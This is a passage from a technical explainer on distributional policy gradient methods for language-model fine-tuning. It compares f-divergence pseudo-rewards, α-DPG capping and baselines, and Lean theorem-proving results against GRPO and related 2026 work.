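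This is probably right, but the standard deviation alone doesn't establish it. Multiplying every pseudo-reward by a constant changes the standard deviation but doesn't make the update's direction less reliable. For a strict filter at π = a, the pseudo-reward has one value for passing texts and another for failing texts. Once we subtract the average, all the usable divergences give the same update up to a constant factor. The gap between these values is 33.3 for forward KL, 3.5 for Jensen-Shannon and 1 for total variation, and an optimizer such as Adam largely cancels these factors. A shortage of passing texts therefore hurts all three about equally at first.

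The differences appear once the policy has moved and the passing texts have unequal ratios. Suppose that π has reached (0.1, 0.05, 0.849, 0.001), so that it writes C too often and almost never writes D. With one adjustable score per text, the expected steps are:

| Objective | Pseudo-reward of D | Expected step for C | Expected step for D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 333 | −0.182 | 0.332 |
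| Jensen-Shannon | 5.1 | 0.069 | 0.005 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

On average, only forward KL substantially corrects the proportions, but this depends entirely on D being sampled. About 77% of batches of 258 texts contain no D, and their updates raise C by about 0.10. In the rest, a single D usually dominates the update. Jensen-Shannon gives a much steadier update that mostly moves probability from failing texts to C, so the pass rate rises reliably while D remains underrepresented for a long time. This fits the higher pass rates that Go and colleagues found with Jensen-Shannon.

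Total variation barely changes the policy here because it gives C the same penalty as the failing texts A and B. All three have more probability than the target gives them, and the penalty doesn't depend on the size of the excess. Near the target the problem is reversed, because even the smallest deviation gets the full 0.5 or −0.5. If the policy writes only C and D and gives C slightly less than its correct two thirds, the expected step for C is about 0.22 however small the shortfall is. When Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 to portray Muslims as favourably as Christians, as judged by a classifier, the original model was already close to the target, and total variation gave noisy gradients and a poor final fit.

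Reverse KL is instead sensitive to texts that the target makes very improbable. In the sentiment task, its pseudo-reward at the start of training is 10 log φ(x) plus a constant. The log term is about −1 for a text with φ(x) = 0.9 and about −46 for one with φ(x) = 0.01. The policy learns to avoid texts like the second, and Go and colleagues connect this to the policy's concentration on a small part of the target.

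### The α-divergence

Kruszewski and colleagues wanted to choose a point between forward and reverse KL, so they applied f-DPG to the α-divergences. Their method, α-DPG, has the pseudo-reward

R(x) = ( (p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1 ) / (1 − α)

At α = 0, R(x) is p(x)/π(x) − 1, which is KL-DPG with its constant baseline. As α approaches 1, R(x) for passing texts approaches log(p(x)/π(x)), the reverse-KL pseudo-reward. For failing texts it is −1/(1−α), which goes to minus infinity. The researchers drop the factor 1/(1−α), so a failing text always gets −1. At α = 0.999, a passing text with p/π = 33.3 gets 0.0035, and one with p/π = 22,000 gets 0.01. The reward then depends almost entirely on whether a text passes, so the algorithm is nearly REINFORCE.

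The researchers also split the α-divergence into one part that depends on the pass rate and one that depends on the proportions among passing texts. Let Z′ be the policy's pass rate and π_b the distribution of its passing texts. For α between 0 and 1,

D_α(π||p) = (1 − Z′^α) / (α(1−α)) + Z′^α · D_α(π_b||p)

As α goes to 0, this becomes the identity Kim and colleagues used for rejection sampling, KL(p||π) = −log Z′ + KL(p||π_b). As α goes to 1, the first term grows without limit unless every text passes, so a small gain in pass rate eventually outweighs any error in the proportions.

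Two policies from the four-text example, the first with better proportions and the second with a higher pass rate, show the change of priorities.

| α | (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.05, 0.849, 0.001) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.74 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 5.18 | 1.88 |

The first policy is closer to the target at α = 0.25, and the second is closer at α = 0.5.

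### Capping the pseudo-reward

A low α leaves the pseudo-reward with large peaks, so Kruszewski and colleagues cap it:

R̂(x) = min( (p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1, M ), with M = 10

The cap takes effect when p/π exceeds 11 at α = 0, 24.5 at α = 0.25, 121 at α = 0.5 and 14,641 at α = 0.75. At higher values of α, the cap has little effect. The researchers report that training without clipping is unstable for small α, such as 0.5 or less. They chose the cap over the frozen proposal distribution of Khalifa and colleagues because the cap doesn't require another copy of the model in memory.

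If we know Z exactly, the cap doesn't change the target. When π = p, every ratio is 1 and every pseudo-reward is 0, which is below the cap, so the policy doesn't change.

The f-DPG theorem leads to a stronger conclusion. The capped pseudo-reward still never decreases as p/π rises, so it belongs to an f-divergence of its own, and that divergence is zero only at π = p. For α = 0 its function is

f(t) = t − 1 − log t for t ≥ 1/11

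and a straight line with slope −10 below that. The line reaches log 11 ≈ 2.4 at t = 0. Omitting a text completely therefore costs 2.4 times its target probability, whereas under forward KL the cost is infinite. A policy that always writes C has a capped divergence of 0.86.

The drawback of the cap is that it weakens the update for texts to which the policy gives too little probability. Without the cap, each text contributes π(x) · p(x)/π(x) = p(x) to the forward-KL update, however rarely the policy produces it. With the cap, it contributes the smaller of p(x) and 11π(x). If π(D) is 0.001, D's contribution falls from 0.333 to 0.011, and if π(D) is one in a million, it falls by a factor of about 30,000. For the second policy in the table above, the cap also changes the expected step for C from −0.18 to 0.09. The policy therefore continues to favour C for a while, as it does under Jensen-Shannon,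 and D recovers only gradually.

### Four samples per problem

In the theorem-proving experiments, each update used 128 problems with four attempted proofs per problem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated Z_c as the average of P_c(x)/π(x|c) over these four proofs, with a minimum of 0.0001 to prevent division by zero when all four fail.

With this estimate, the cap of 10 should never take effect, because self-normalization, which CDPG also uses, already limits the pseudo-reward. The ratio p/π for a proof is four times its share of the group's total weight, so it can't exceed 4, and R̂ can't exceed 3. The instability without clipping presumably arose with a different estimate of Z_c or because of an implementation detail. In one ablation, the researchers estimated Z_c beforehand from 128 samples of the original model. The ratio could then exceed 4, but they found no clear advantage over using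 four samples.

The baseline for each proof is the average pseudo-reward of the other three, called a leave-one-out baseline. If α = 0 and only one proof in a group passes, the pseudo-rewards are 3, −1, −1 and −1. The passing proof has a baseline of −1 and an advantage of 4, while each failing proof has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −4/3. If all four fail, every advantage is zero.

Leaving a proof out of its own baseline normally keeps the gradient unbiased, because the baseline then doesn't depend on that proof. Here the baseline still depends on it slightly, because all four proofs affect the estimate of Z_c. GRPO instead subtracts the average of the whole group. For groups of four, this multiplies every advantage by 3/4, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

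Self-normalization can penalize passing proofs when several in a group pass. At α = 0, a proof's advantage is positive only if it has more than a quarter of the group's weight. Long proofs can have very unequal weights, so one passing proof can have almost all of the weight while the others receive nearly the same penalty as a failure. This may be one reason a low α improves accuracy so little. At α = 0.999, all the passing proofs in a group have almost the same pseudo-reward.

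### Results on Lean proofs

The prover was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, and the filter was Lean, which checks formal proofs automatically. Kruszewski and colleagues took 10,000 solvable problems from the Lean Workbook dataset and held out 200 for testing. They trained the model for 200 updates of 512 proofs each. They then drew 256 proofs for every test problem and measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256, the share of problems with at least one success in 256 attempts.

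| Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α = 0.75 | 64.8 | 86.5 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.95 | 68.6 | 84.5 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 |
| α = 0.98 | 69.8 | 83.5 |
| α = 0.99 | 70.6 | 82.5 |
| α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 |
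| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| Direct training for pass@k | 55.9 | 87.5 |

The α = 0 row uses forward KL with the cap, the lower bound on Z_c and the four-sample estimate. Kruszewski and colleagues report no score without the cap, so the table doesn't show how the original KL-DPG would perform.

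Raising α from 0 to 0.999 raises pass@1 by ten points but lowers pass@256 by 6.5. GRPO has nearly the same profile as α = 0.999, as expected, since both methods are close to REINFORCE. GRPO does far better than the original model with a single attempt, but the original model does better once each gets 16 attempts. The proofs also use a smaller variety of tactics and lemmas as α rises. On one test problem, the researchers sampled 16 proofs from the GRPO model, and all were identical.

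The smaller differences are less certain because each test problem changes pass@256 by half a percentage point. The best score, at α = 0.25, is 177 problems out of 200, compared with 173 for the original model. Kruszewski and colleagues count three problems that became unsolvable at this setting, so about seven must have become solvable. Ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. Pass@256 changes by more than four problems even between neighbouring settings of α. It drops by nine between 0.96 and 0.97, probably because of chance differences between runs.

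Simpler methods come close to several of these results. GRPO with a strong KL penalty, which minimizes a reverse KL, solved 174 problems with a pass@1 of 60.7%, slightly below α = 0 on both measures. GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs matched α = 0.9. The main practical advantage of α-DPG is that one parameter, α, covers the whole range.

It's also unclear whether the table shows what each divergence prefers or only how far each run got. The target for α = 0 solves every problem that the original model can ever solve, on the first attempt, but the trained policy succeeds 61.8% of the time. The penalized GRPO run was also far from its target. According to a formula in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, the softened target has a pass rate of

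Z_c e^(1/β) / (1 − Z_c + Z_c e^(1/β))

With the penalty of β = 0.1 used in that run, a problem that the original model solves 1% of the time has a target pass rate of 99.6%.

Training also included few attempts at hard problems. Each one came up about 2.6 times, so the model attempted about ten proofs of it. If the original model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten is correct. Most of the coverage at low α therefore probably comes from changing the original model less and from generalization between problems.

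Kruszewski and colleagues propose starting with a low α and raising it during training, which could distinguish between the two explanations. If the final model were more diverse than one trained at a high α throughout, the path of training would matter. If it were equally narrow, the cause would be the policy preferred at high α. They note as a limitation that they used only one task and one original model.

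### Later tests and extensions

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* tests the preferred policies in an example small enough to compute every gradient exactly. Each text has three tokens from a vocabulary of three and passes if the first token equals the last. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't represent the target.

The policy with the lowest forward KL passes only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the original model. By Kim and colleagues' identity, rejecting its failures would reduce its divergence from the target by −log 0.39, or 0.94, from 1.02 to less than 0.1. Reverse-KL training on the softened target instead puts 97% of the probability on a single passing text at β = 0.1, and its forward KL reaches about 6.3 for very small β. There is no noise in these results, so a low pass rate under forward KL can also come from the limits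 of the policy.

The best evidence on other tasks comes from a related method with a different target. In *Listwise Policy Optimization*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a group of K responses to each prompt and give each response a target share that grows with its reward. Each response's share under the policy is 1/K at the first update and changes as the policy is updated. For forward KL, a response's multiplier is its target share minus its current share, so it can't exceed 1 in absolute value, and the multipliers in a group sum to zero.

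At the first update, α-DPG with α = 0 has the same form, because its advantage is proportional to a text's share of the weight minus 1/K. But the target shares differ. Qu and colleagues compute theirs from the reward and the current policy, so their target changes as the policy changes, and they include no penalty for moving away from the original model.

The experiments covered models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, programming and geometry. Forward KL beat reverse KL on pass@k in 13 of 15 comparisons, and it beat the matching policy-gradient method, such as GRPO, in all 15. It also beat the policy-gradient methods on pass@1 in 13 of 15. These results support using forward KL to preserve coverage on more than one task, but the experiments didn't test imitation of a fixed p.

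One of their ablations is directly relevant to DPG. They kept the target shares but stopped subtracting the current ones, which made every multiplier positive. Performance on mathematics problems dropped severely. Since the target was the same, the likely cause is the loss of the subtraction, which acts as a baseline.

Other work from 2026 also aims for bounded rewards. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a model to be correct and to resemble human demonstrations. It rewards correct outputs with a discriminator's probability, which lies between 0 and 1. This reward corresponds to another f-divergence, the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. In preference training, chosen and rejected responses are sampled directly from the two distributions that a divergence compares. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) extends this approach to verifiable rewards, where the algorithm has to construct the two distributions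 from the rewards.

*SAGE* (2026) objects that forward KL covers modes indiscriminately and may put probability on texts that earn no reward. The objection is weaker when the target is a filter, because the target then gives failing texts no probability and forward KL never trains the policy to write them. However, forward KL removes failing texts slowly.
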